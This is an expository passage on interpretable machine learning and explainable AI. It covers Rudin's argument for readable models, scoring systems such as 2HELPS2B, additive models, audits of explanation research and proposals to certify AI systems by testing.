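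A rule can even match a model's outputs while misrepresenting how the model produced them. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. ProPublica had allowed for age and criminal history, but only with a linear model, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so the simple model could give weight to race even if COMPAS never used it. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

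Rudin's argument works best against an explanation that stands in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as a counterfactual explanation, can be exactly true, and a lender can confirm it by running the model once on the altered application. Rudin objects that such explanations are incomplete. An applicant who hears that she should earn more might have found it easier to pay off a debt, and the lender doesn't know which would be easier for her. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) restates Rudin's first premise as the more cautious claim that a separate explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, which is easier to defend. Rudin's step from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model is weaker, because a hospital may have other evidence about its model, such as results from other hospitals.

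Complicated models also cause trouble in ordinary use. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to account for it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the model leaves it out. A judge who could read the model would see that. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries for each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

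### Scores and rules that fit on a card

*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes a program that learns *scoring systems*, which add up a few small whole numbers. Doctors have long used scoring systems that experts wrote by hand. One that the program learned, 2HELPS2B, estimates the risk that an intensive-care patient will have a seizure in the next 24 hours. The program learned it from 5,427 recordings of brain activity from 41 hospitals, and the score uses six of the 87 features in the data for each patient.

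| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any of the standard patterns at more than 2 cycles a second | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges (spikes typical of epilepsy) | 1 |
| Any of three particular patterns that doctors associate with seizures | 1 |
| Patterns with fast or sharp activity on top of them | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

A patient with epileptiform discharges, earlier seizures and brief rhythmic discharges gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points. The formula that turns a total s into a risk is

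p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − 3))

which gives 73% for 4 points. The doctor doesn't need the formula, because the card lists the results: under 5% for 0 points, 12% for 1, 27% for 2, 50% for 3, 73% for 4, 88% for 5 and over 95% for 6 or more. If she decides that the brief discharges came from the patient moving, she takes off two points and the risk drops to 27%. She can also see that the score leaves out the patient's medication, and allow for it.

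To choose the points, the program minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ s(xᵢ))) + C × (number of features used)

Here yᵢ is 1 if patient i had a seizure and −1 otherwise, and s(xᵢ) is the patient's total, including a constant such as the −3 above. The first part grows when patients with high totals stay well or patients with low totals have seizures. The second part adds a penalty C for each feature in the score. Because the points must be whole numbers, a computer cannot approach the best answer through ever smaller adjustments, so developers often fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights. Rounding can delete useful features or distort the risks. Ustun and Rudin's program searches the whole numbers directly and can often prove that no better score exists under the same restrictions.

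The proof matters when a score performs badly, because the developers then know that the restrictions caused the poor performance, not the search. Ustun and Rudin measure performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has a seizure above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. When doctors asked for a version with at most four features and several other restrictions, the program found one with an AUC of 0.801. The best alternative method that met every restriction reached 0.745. A hospital that had tried only the alternative methods might have dropped its restrictions unnecessarily.

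Two hospitals began using 2HELPS2B after a test on 2,000 new cases. After a year, doctors were monitoring each patient for 63.6% less time, according to Kingery's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, an article from Duke University, where Rudin works. Kingery writes that this let them monitor nearly three times as many patients and saved $6.1 million. Kingery mentions no control group, so part of the change may have had other causes.

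A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules that the user tries in order. Rudin gives an example that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

- if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest;
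- otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises the share of training cases classified wrongly plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. A defence lawyer can see from the first line that the list treats young men differently from young women, and can challenge it.

### Additive models and the asthma patients

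Few medical risks rise in neat steps, and a *generalised additive model* can follow them more closely. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Suppose y is 1 if a patient with pneumonia dies and 0 otherwise. E[y] is then the probability p of death, and g converts it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). β₀ is a baseline, and each fᵢ is a curve that the computer learns for one feature. A doctor can read from the curve's graph how much a given age or temperature adds to the log-odds, without needing a formula for fᵢ. Developers can also include terms for a few pairs of features, which they show as coloured grids.

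In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. A patient with both who is otherwise average has a total of −0.85, or a 30% risk. If the patient also has asthma, and the asthma term is −0.4 (an invented value), the total falls to −1.25 and the risk to 22%.

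The model did learn a negative term for asthma, because patients with asthma got the prompt treatment that Molnar describes, usually in intensive care. Caruana and colleagues trace the discovery to a project in the mid-1990s to find low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home. Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the team also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The team reasoned that the networks must have learned the same thing.

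They knew several ways to correct a neural network for asthma, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had seen. If pregnant women also received especially prompt care, for example, the network's predictions might lead doctors to send them home. The team instead used logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma by hand. The rules had exposed a fault in the data that affected every model, including the neural network.

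In the additive model, a developer can delete the asthma curve, which returns the example patient to 30%, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push the predictions up or down overall. Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model would have less predictable effects, since the remaining curves can change when a correlated feature disappears, as Caruana and colleagues warn. A doctor has to choose the value for a redrawn curve, because the records contain too few asthmatic patients without prompt treatment to estimate it.

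The other curves showed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that prompt care was again the reason. Nobody in the 1990s project had noticed these two effects, although its rules and its logistic regression were readable. People can therefore miss problems even in a readable model. The heart rate curve looked strange because hospital staff had entered normal rates as 0, and the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), Caruana adds heart disease and an obstructed airway to the conditions that seem protective. He also advises readers to be suspicious of jumps at round numbers, which almost always come from human habits or policies.

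### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

DARPA's planners assumed a trade-off between accuracy and readability. Rudin calls it a myth that there must be one, at least for *structured data*, meaning tables whose features are already meaningful, such as age or blood pressure. Three medical comparisons give an idea of how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model.

| Task | Readable model | AUC | Less readable model | AUC |
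|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | Additive model with 56 terms | 0.858 | LogitBoost, which combines many small models | 0.849 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | Additive model with about 4,500 terms | 0.7833 | LogitBoost | 0.7835 |
| Seizure in intensive care | 2HELPS2B, six features | 0.819 | Logistic regression with 26 features | 0.845 |

The additive models lost essentially no accuracy. The seizure score lost a little, and would correctly rank two or three fewer of every 100 pairs of patients than the longer model. These figures come from researchers who design readable models, and Rudin herself complains that machine-learning authors tend to tune their own methods more carefully than rival ones. Caruana and colleagues report no additive model for the records on which the 1990s networks led by 0.86 to 0.77, so the largest gap remains unexplained.

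Rudin's best-known comparison is between the Broward County rule list and COMPAS, which have similar rates of false positives and false negatives. Courts apparently gain no accuracy from COMPAS's secrecy, but the comparison is weak evidence about whether complexity helps, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. A 2018 contest on credit risk is better evidence. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but Rudin's team entered an additive model, which matched the black boxes and won a prize.

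She also argues that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset makes readable models look worse than they are, because it leaves out the improvements people can make to the data after reading a model. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by correcting mistakes in the data that they found by reading the models.

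Recent work supports Rudin's view for many tabular datasets, but not all. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small. Additive models lose accuracy when the answer depends on interactions among many features. For example, if a drug were dangerous only for old patients with kidney disease who also took a second drug, a sum of functions of one or two features could not properly represent that risk. The paper also finds that boosted decision trees generally beat deep networks on tabular data, so a fair test of a readable model should compare it with boosted trees too.

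*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. *Symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula, and additive models built from small trees did best at predicting quantities. Models that had to be as short as possible took significantly longer to train. The quality of interpretable models varied widely, so a hospital that tried only one might wrongly conclude that readability requires a large loss of accuracy. The study ranked only interpretable methods, so it can't show how they compare with black boxes.

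Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin describes networks that learn typical parts of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and classify a photograph by adding up how closely its parts resemble them. So far these networks have been roughly as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A viewer can see which parts the network matched, and those matches determine the answer. However, the layers that calculate the resemblance are still an ordinary neural network, so the viewer can't see why it scored two patches as similar.

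Rudin expects readable models to do well because real data are limited and noisy, so many quite different models often fit them about equally well. She calls the set of all models with close to the best accuracy the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Rudin presents this as an argument from likelihood, and it does not guarantee that a simple model exists for a particular problem. Even where one exists, finding it can take a great deal of computing and expert time.

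She thinks the effort is worthwhile when mistakes are serious, but sees that companies have little reason to make it, since few customers would pay for a three-line list. She therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems easier to enforce, because a regulator would not have to decide what counts as equal accuracy.

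### When a readable model is hard to read

Rudin replies that each person may need only one line of a rule, even if the whole rule is 400 lines and too long to keep in mind. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has both a short credit history and a bad past account, or at least four bad accounts, or both a recent missed payment and a high share of missed payments. Even if the rule had hundreds of such conditions, a refused applicant would need to see only the one she met. That condition would be a complete and faithful reason for the refusal, whereas an explanation from LIME is not guaranteed to be.

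It helps less with checking the whole model, because the bank's auditor still has hundreds of conditions to read. Caruana and colleagues had the same problem with their hospital-return model. They could not present all of its roughly 4,500 terms, so they showed the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients. A faulty term that mattered only for other patients would not have appeared. A reader of a model this large still has to sample individual decisions, though she knows the explanations are faithful.

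Short models can mislead too. Suppose a hospital records every temperature twice and the two readings always agree. A model that adds 1 risk point per degree for the first reading makes the same predictions as one that adds 3 for the first and subtracts 2 for the second. In the second model, a higher second reading seems to protect the patient. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (John, 2025) describes several ways in which data can fail to determine a model's curves, and urges restraint in calling such models interpretable or fit for safety-critical use. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can have significantly different graphs. Haufe and colleagues point out that even a unique best linear model can give a large weight to a suppressor variable, though they accept that a short model leaves fewer features to investigate.

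Rudin regards the abundance of good models as an advantage, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. The models do not always vary, however. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) used Ustun and Rudin's program to predict new offences in Kentucky, training it five times for each kind of offence on overlapping parts of a large dataset. In several cases, all five resulting models were identical. When the models do vary, a company could pick the one whose curves look most innocent. Readers could still see the company's calculation, but could not safely infer from it what causes disease or crime.

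Nobody has a readable version of a large language model. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but she was drawing on work in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data mostly come in tables. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a 2026 position paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, still favors interpretable models wherever feasible. It acknowledges that no such design is known for language models and other large general-purpose models, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for them.

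## The view that goals and tests must come before new methods

People who have to rely on post-hoc methods need a way to tell good methods from bad ones, and several researchers who work on explanation think the field cannot yet offer one. They want anyone who proposes a method to state its purpose and then show that the method achieves it. "It shows which features matter" is too vague to test, so the stated purpose should be more specific, such as letting a doctor find out whether the infection warning depends on blood-culture orders. To test whether a method does this, a researcher could train one network that depends on the orders and one that doesn't, give doctors the explanations from both, and count how many doctors can tell which is which.

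### Eight misconceptions

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, describe eight beliefs that they consider common in the field but mistaken. The most important, in their view, is that an explanation method needs no purpose. They sketch a typical paper of this kind, which opens with the problem of black boxes, mentions trust or debugging, presents some theorems, and ends with pictures that look as anyone would expect. The reader never learns why the pictures count as explanations, or who could use them and for what.

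Researchers can't just find the single best method and use it for everything, because the purposes of explanations conflict. Suppose a bank refuses a loan partly because the applicant is 62. If she wants to know how to get the loan next time, the explanation should leave out her age, which she can't change. But her age is what she most needs to hear about if she wants to contest the refusal as discrimination.

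Freiesleben and König also object to benchmarks without a ground truth. Benchmarks worked for machine learning because everyone could compare a model's answers with known right ones. Explanations usually have no known right answer. Some researchers therefore define a desirable property themselves, optimise their method for it, and then score other people's methods on it, including methods built for quite different uses. Freiesleben and König call such benchmarks advertisement space. They would accept either a benchmark that measures how well an explanation serves a stated purpose or a careful qualitative evaluation without a benchmark.

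One of the two misconceptions about people is that researchers should give them explanations they find intuitive. An explanation gives the actual reasons for a decision, while a justification gives good reasons for it. A plausible list of features that doesn't reflect the actual reasons is therefore only a justification. Developers who adjust a method until people like its output may end up producing justifications.

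Freiesleben and König also argue that not every paper on explainable AI needs a study with human participants. They agree that such studies can show which explanations suit a particular audience. But what counts as an explanation is a conceptual question, and researchers must work on it with analysis and mathematics because there are far too many possible explanations to test them all on people.

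The remaining three concern the model. Freiesleben and König doubt many researchers' assumption that neural networks learn the same concepts as humans, so that one neuron might stand for "wing". Some training techniques are designed to spread information over many neurons, and switching off the supposed wing neuron in a bird classifier changes its answers little, if at all. They also argue that people share concepts because they have to communicate, which a classifier doesn't have to do. This argument fits image classifiers better than language models, which learn from human communication.

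Freiesleben and König also reject the idea that explanation methods can be wrong. Other researchers have shown that a developer can build a model for which LIME or SHAP returns whatever explanation the developer chooses. Freiesleben and König reply that a simple description of a complicated model must leave things out, and that LIME still correctly reports what it computes. This doesn't help a doctor who wanted to know something else. They do accept that such manipulation shows how hard the outputs are to interpret, and they recommend combining several kinds of evidence, since a developer who manipulates one method's output is unlikely to manipulate them all.

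The last misconception is that running a model on inputs unlike its training data is harmless. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all do this to some extent. Models that agree on realistic inputs can give very different outputs on unrealistic ones, so the results are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues defended marginal Shapley values, which rely on such inputs, as true to the model. Freiesleben and König grant that such inputs help with debugging and robustness checks, but think that for most purposes people want to know how the model behaves on cases it was trained to handle.

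They conclude from these criticisms that authors should begin with a purpose and derive the test from it. Authors should say whether they are explaining the model's output or the real outcome, because "why did the network return 0.80?" and "why does this patient have an infection?" have different answers. They should also tell readers how to interpret the method's output, including what a negative or near-zero score means, and when to use a different method. They should draw on philosophy, psychology and ethics as well as computer science, though not every paper needs an author from each.

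### Methods before objectives

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field developed methods before it had objectives or criteria for judging them, so nobody can compare the results or build on them. They don't call for a pause in developing methods. Their criticism applies to methods meant to help people, so they exempt research that studies the inside of networks mainly for scientific understanding. They describe four challenges, concerning definitions, properties, evaluation and applications.

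Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of an explanation, or on what a particular kind, such as a feature attribution, should contain. The settings of a method often have no clear meaning either. In the lender example, a narrower width σ lowered LIME's scores for both income and postcode, but it isn't clear from LIME's definition what a user can learn from a narrow width that they can't learn from a wide one. Moshkovitz and colleagues think counterfactual explanations are better defined, because "the smallest change that would have altered the decision" is a clear target.

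Researchers also need to specify which properties an explanation should have for its purpose. Faithfulness is usually one of them, but there are several ways to test it. A researcher can scramble the model's parameters and see whether the explanation changes, alter the high-scoring features and see whether the output changes, or remove those features and retrain. A method may pass one test and fail another. Even a faithful explanation can be useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heat map that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist had already found, but gives her no information about the diagnosis or what to do next.

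Researchers can evaluate explanations by proving that a property holds, computing a score automatically, or running an experiment in which people use the explanations for a task. They seldom connect the three, so it is unclear whether a method with a better faithfulness score helps anyone find a fault. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose checking the automatic scores against human performance, one task at a time. Suppose doctors notice the dependence on culture orders more often when the list of features is short. Length would then be a useful score for that task, and researchers could use it to screen new methods and test only the best ones on doctors. If length made no difference, they would have no reason to score methods on it.

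The challenge of applications is to connect explanations to action. A doctor who discovers that the network depends on culture orders can't retrain it. The vendor can, but an attribution score isn't enough to decide whether to remove the feature, collect different data or add a constraint. Moshkovitz and colleagues want developers to specify what can be changed in response to an explanation, who may change it, and how the change would affect the rest of the system.

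They turn these demands into a checklist for papers. Authors should state a precise objective, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that fits the objective, describe a real use for the explanations, and evaluate them with people who use them that way. They concede that perhaps no single paper does all five, though earlier papers have done each one separately.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer objections. One is that many current methods are too flawed to be worth building theory around, so researchers should drop them and try something new. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations would consist of goals and tests for future methods, and need not be theorems about existing ones. Another objection is that a quick, unrigorous method can help practitioners now, whereas foundations may take years. They answer that clear principles would prevent wasted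 effort and lead to larger advances later, which is plausible but still a forecast.

A stronger objection is that deep learning also grew by trial and error, and its theory still lags behind practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning's developers could see their progress in rising accuracy on shared benchmarks, and that explanation research has no such signal.

The shortcuts that researchers have found with heat maps are a partial counterexample to this view. Lapuschkin and colleagues had no agreed definition of a correct heat map when they discovered that a classifier relied on a source tag in horse pictures, and they confirmed it as clearly as any benchmark could by editing the pictures. But this tested the classifier directly and confirmed only one finding. They could not learn from it how often such heat maps miss a fault or point to one that isn't there.

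### A correct answer for each purpose

Haufe and colleagues go further and ask for a formal definition of a correct explanation for each purpose. They argue that, at present, what an algorithm is supposed to find is often defined only by the algorithm itself. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues never defined which features LIME should highlight, so there is no standard for judging whether it highlights the right ones.

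Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers first ask the people concerned what they need to know, and translate this into a formal problem. The researchers would then design a method for that problem, analyse it mathematically, and test it on data for which they know the right answer. They would work on other qualities, such as robustness, only after that.

They use three people to show why one definition is not enough. A regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model. A doctor wants to be sure that a clinical model doesn't rely on something with no biological relevance. A developer wants to know which features the model uses at all, so that she can delete the others. A complete list of the features that affect the output would be correct for the developer but could mislead the doctor, because it would include any suppressor variable, which the model uses only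 to remove noise from another feature.

Stating the problem formally can also reveal that the available data can't answer it. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues on advising people what to change in the real world to get a better decision. Such advice generally requires complete knowledge of how the features cause one another, which observational records alone do not provide. A developer who began with an algorithm might never notice this problem, because the algorithm would output advice anyway.

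Researchers usually have to create data with known answers themselves. In one benchmark, they added artificial lesions to brain scans, so they knew which pixels contained the evidence. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, add the condition that the model should get almost every case right. A model with mediocre accuracy may not have learned to look for lesions, and a faithful explanation of it would then seem to fail the test.

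Haufe and colleagues admit that made-up data can't reproduce everything about real data, so a benchmark is better at ruling methods out than at showing that they will work in a hospital. They don't think expert judgement can solve this problem, because an expert may reject a correct explanation if the model has found a pattern that doctors don't know about yet. There is also no way to prove that a formal definition captures what the doctor wanted to know. They suggest that the people who need the explanation work out the definition together with those who write it. This may be the most difficult part of the proposal, because a method could pass every test based on the wrong definition.

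All this is compatible with Freiesleben and König's claim that explanation methods can't be wrong, though the two seem to conflict. SHAP scores can be right or wrong only once somebody has said what they are for.

### What researchers found when they counted papers

Freiesleben and König avoid naming the papers they have in mind, so their essay doesn't show how common the problems are. Other researchers have tried to count how often these problems occur.

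Moshkovitz and colleagues studied papers from three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in 2023 and 2024, though their detailed results also include ICLR 2025. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select papers mainly about explainability. They also used it to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 papers. According to its answers, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% gave a formal definition of explainability or interpretability, and 11% included a user study.

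These figures describe what papers claim, and the language model did not judge whether the claims were true. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so few checked, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere between 70% and 96%. A high rate would also reveal little about how well the model identifies rare features. If 11% of papers have a user study, a program that always answered "no" would be correct for 89% of papers.

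The criticism is mainly of post-hoc explanations, but only a quarter of the sampled papers were mainly about them. Half were mainly about models that are interpretable by design. Machine-learning conferences also publish new methods on every subject, so without a figure for other topics, it is hard to know whether 77% is unusual.

Nauta and colleagues read their papers themselves. They searched twelve major computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles containing words such as "explain" and "interpretable", and found 606 papers. After they removed workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant papers, 361 remained, and 312 of those introduced a new method. Of the 312, a third supported the method only with examples that looked convincing, 58% included quantitative tests, and 22% included user studies. Experts in the field where the method would be used took part in 23% of the user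 studies, or about one in twenty of the 312 papers. The share of papers with quantitative tests rose slightly over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

Nauta and colleagues also drew up twelve properties of a good explanation, all with names that begin with "co", and sorted the quantitative tests by which properties they measured.

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
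| Correctness | How faithful is the explanation to the model? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
| Contrastivity | Does it distinguish this output from other possible ones? |
| Covariate complexity | Can people understand the features in it and how they interact? |
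| Compactness | How short is it? |
| Composition | How clear are its format and organisation? |
| Confidence | Does it include a measure of certainty, and is that accurate? |
| Context | Does it suit this user's needs? |
| Coherence | Does it agree with what people already know and believe? |
| Controllability | Can the user correct it or interact with it? |

Correctness is another name for faithfulness, and coherence for plausibility. Most of the papers with quantitative tests covered only one or two of the twelve properties. Coherence was one of the two that researchers tested most often, ahead of correctness, so they were more likely to measure whether an explanation matched people's expectations than whether it matched the model. Anyone who wants to find faults needs the opposite priority, because a method that always highlighted what a doctor expects to see would score excellently on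 coherence but never reveal a shortcut.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure for user studies in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of research papers and preprints, and found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. A second search, for papers that also mentioned tests with people, returned 253. Three people scored each of these. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested an explanation with people. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers in the first search.

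Both numbers in this division depend heavily on the keywords. The 18,254 papers can include, for example, a study in which chemists apply SHAP to their own data and claim nothing about how well people understand explanations. A paper was counted among the 253 only if it used a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The list did not include "study", "survey" or "participants", so a paper whose abstract reported "a user study with 60 participants" and used none of the listed phrases would be counted as having no human tests.

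Suh and colleagues did not check a sample of the other 18,001 papers. If 5% of those had tested explanations with people, that would add 900 papers and raise the rate to 5.6%. Suh and colleagues rightly point out that even a tenfold error would raise the rate only to 7%. User studies are uncommon on every count, but 0.7% is best read as a minimum. The 0.7% figure also can't be combined with the other audits to show a decline from 22% to 11% to less than 1%, since each audit covers a different kind of paper. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their method to a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference from 2025, the share with user studies was 19% at one and 20% at the other.

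The quality of the studies matters as well as their number. Of the 128 studies Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Some asked participants little more than whether an explanation was explainable. Some compared an explanation with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

### How much an explanation gives its user to work with

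As part of the DARPA programme, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) examined the explanations themselves in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*. From 165 reports they kept 33 that showed real output from an explanation system, and these described 34 systems. They graded each system on a seven-level scale by how well it helps a person work out how the AI reaches its answers and when it goes wrong. A system's grade was the highest level reached by any part of its explanation.

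| Level | What the user gets | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | The features the AI looked at | 9 |
| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | 3 |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | 2 |
| 4. Reasoning | The rules by which it decides | 6 |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got cases wrong | 0 |
| 6. Exploration | Ways to see how a changed input would affect the output | 12 |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to give feedback that improves the AI or its explanations | 2 |

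The last column adds up the individual grades in the article. The article's conclusion mentions only 11 systems at the top two levels, but 14 systems received those grades. Afroogh and colleagues cite the study as evidence that most explanation systems are shallow, whereas Hoffman and colleagues call the proportion at level 6 relatively high and see progress. The counts partly support both readings.

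For someone checking a system, the empty fifth row matters more than the average. Only one of the 34 systems explained why the AI had failed, and it is listed at level 6 because it also let users explore. Most of the other systems at level 6 are there because they offered counterfactuals, which a system can do without showing its user a mistake.

The scale also doesn't measure whether an explanation is faithful to how the system works. One system reached level 4 with sentences that gave reasons for a game-playing program's moves but did not describe how the program worked. Grading took a good deal of judgement, too. The first two raters agreed on only about half of the systems, and the team revised its definitions and discussed the cases until everyone agreed. Even so, the article describes two image-search systems in almost the same words but puts one at level 6 and the other at level 7.

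### What practitioners say

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanations in a recent project. Most worked at universities, and only six worked in industry. Eighteen chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because of the research behind it. Twelve had measured the correctness of their explanations with a quantitative metric, and four had run a user study.

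Fifteen of the 34 (44.1%) reported that they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Yet 26, about three quarters, found that explanations had helped them at least moderately. At least seven people (15 + 26 − 34) must therefore have found explanations helpful without knowing how to check their quality.

That can be rational. An engineer who sees the culture order at the top of a list can remove it from the network's input and see whether the warnings change. If she finds a real fault this way, the explanation has helped her even though she never measured its quality. Debugging and improving a model was a goal for 18 of the respondents.

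Other answers suggest a less favorable interpretation. Twenty respondents wanted explanations to enhance trust, and a plausible but false explanation can do that as well as a true one. Five had not checked their explanations and assumed they were correct because they matched expectations. People who work like this may find explanations helpful precisely when they show nothing unexpected, and a shortcut would be unexpected. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood, and note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey.

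Some respondents may have had more than faithfulness in mind when they answered the question about quality. Nine people in the survey had used only interpretable models, whose explanations are faithful by construction. All nine found them at least moderately helpful, but three said they hadn't known how to check quality. Those three may have been unsure whether the explanations were clear or useful to their audience.

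The survey is reasonable evidence that people who use explanations value them and lack an agreed way to test them. It can't show how often the explanations exposed real faults, because respondents reported whether explanations had helped with their goals. Asking each person about the last fault an explanation had led them to, and how they had confirmed it, would have been more informative. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves say it is an open problem whether explanations can help validate a model for real-world use, and whether validation needs them at all.

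## The view that systems should be tested instead of explained

If nobody can tell whether an explanation is any good, a hospital could skip explanations and count how often its infection warning is right. Afroogh and colleagues recommend roughly this in a position paper with 49 authors from universities and technology companies. They argue that post-hoc explanations cannot give users good grounds for trust, and that experts should certify AI systems by agreed tests.

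They criticise only explanations that aim to build or adjust users' trust, which was DARPA's main goal for the field. They accept that developers can debug models with LIME, SHAP and heat maps, so their criticism doesn't apply to Lapuschkin and colleagues' discovery of the source tag. But they count doctors and regulators as users, along with the public, and they reject the idea that a doctor should read a list of scores to decide whether to believe the warning.

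### Two paradoxes

A full account of how the infection network calculates a risk of 0.80 would be faithful, but no doctor could follow it. A list of four scores is easy to follow but leaves out nearly everything the network does. Afroogh and colleagues call this the *deep-superficial paradox* and conclude that explanations cannot be both truthful and useful.

The conflict is real, but it looks more like a trade-off than a paradox. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) compare it to the conflict between cutting health costs and keeping people alive. Nobody proposes giving up either of those aims. A short statement can also be entirely true if, like a counterfactual explanation, it claims little.

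The *proxy model paradox* is more formal. Let M₁ be the black box and M₂ a simpler model that explains it. If M₂ matches M₁ completely and faithfully, then M₁ is itself interpretable and M₂ is unnecessary. If M₂ doesn't match, people need a third model, M₃, to explain how M₂ relates to M₁, and the same problem arises for M₃, and so on without end. Afroogh and colleagues compare this to Russell's paradox, the contradiction in set theory about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

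However, neither half of their argument is a contradiction. An M₂ that made the network unnecessary would be an excellent result. If M₂ were only approximate, the hospital could run both models on the same patients to measure how often and for whom M₂ was wrong, without needing an M₃. The argument then reduces to Rudin's objection to approximate explanations.

### Certification by experts

Afroogh and colleagues also list five assumptions behind explainable AI that they consider false. One is that people must know how a system works before they will trust it. They cite studies in which people's acceptance of automated decisions depended on factors such as the difficulty of the task, not on whether the system was a black box. But these studies are about what makes people accept a system, and a hospital wants to know whether people should accept it. The assumption that explanations bring trust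 to the right level is closer to that question. Afroogh and colleagues dispute it by citing research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. They also deny that an AI system can produce reliable knowledge without continuing checks by experts.

Under their proposal, scientists would keep studying how networks work inside, but a hospital that wants to use one would only need to verify what it does. They give the example of paracetamol. Nobody fully understands how it works, but people have used it safely for decades because of clinical testing. Patients take it because they trust doctors and pharmacists. For AI, experts in each field would agree on standard tests and criteria, and certificates would record how a system performed under controlled conditions. Audits would then track its accuracy in different settings, and other qualified experts could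 challenge the results.

This is still an outline, without sample sizes or acceptable error rates. It also mixes two tasks for experts, certifying a system's performance and verifying its outputs before anyone relies on them. Verifying an output works if an expert can recognise a right answer. A doctor can't do that with an infection warning, because she would have to wait for the laboratory, and if she could already tell, she wouldn't need the warning. For predictions, experts therefore have to rely mainly on certifying the system.

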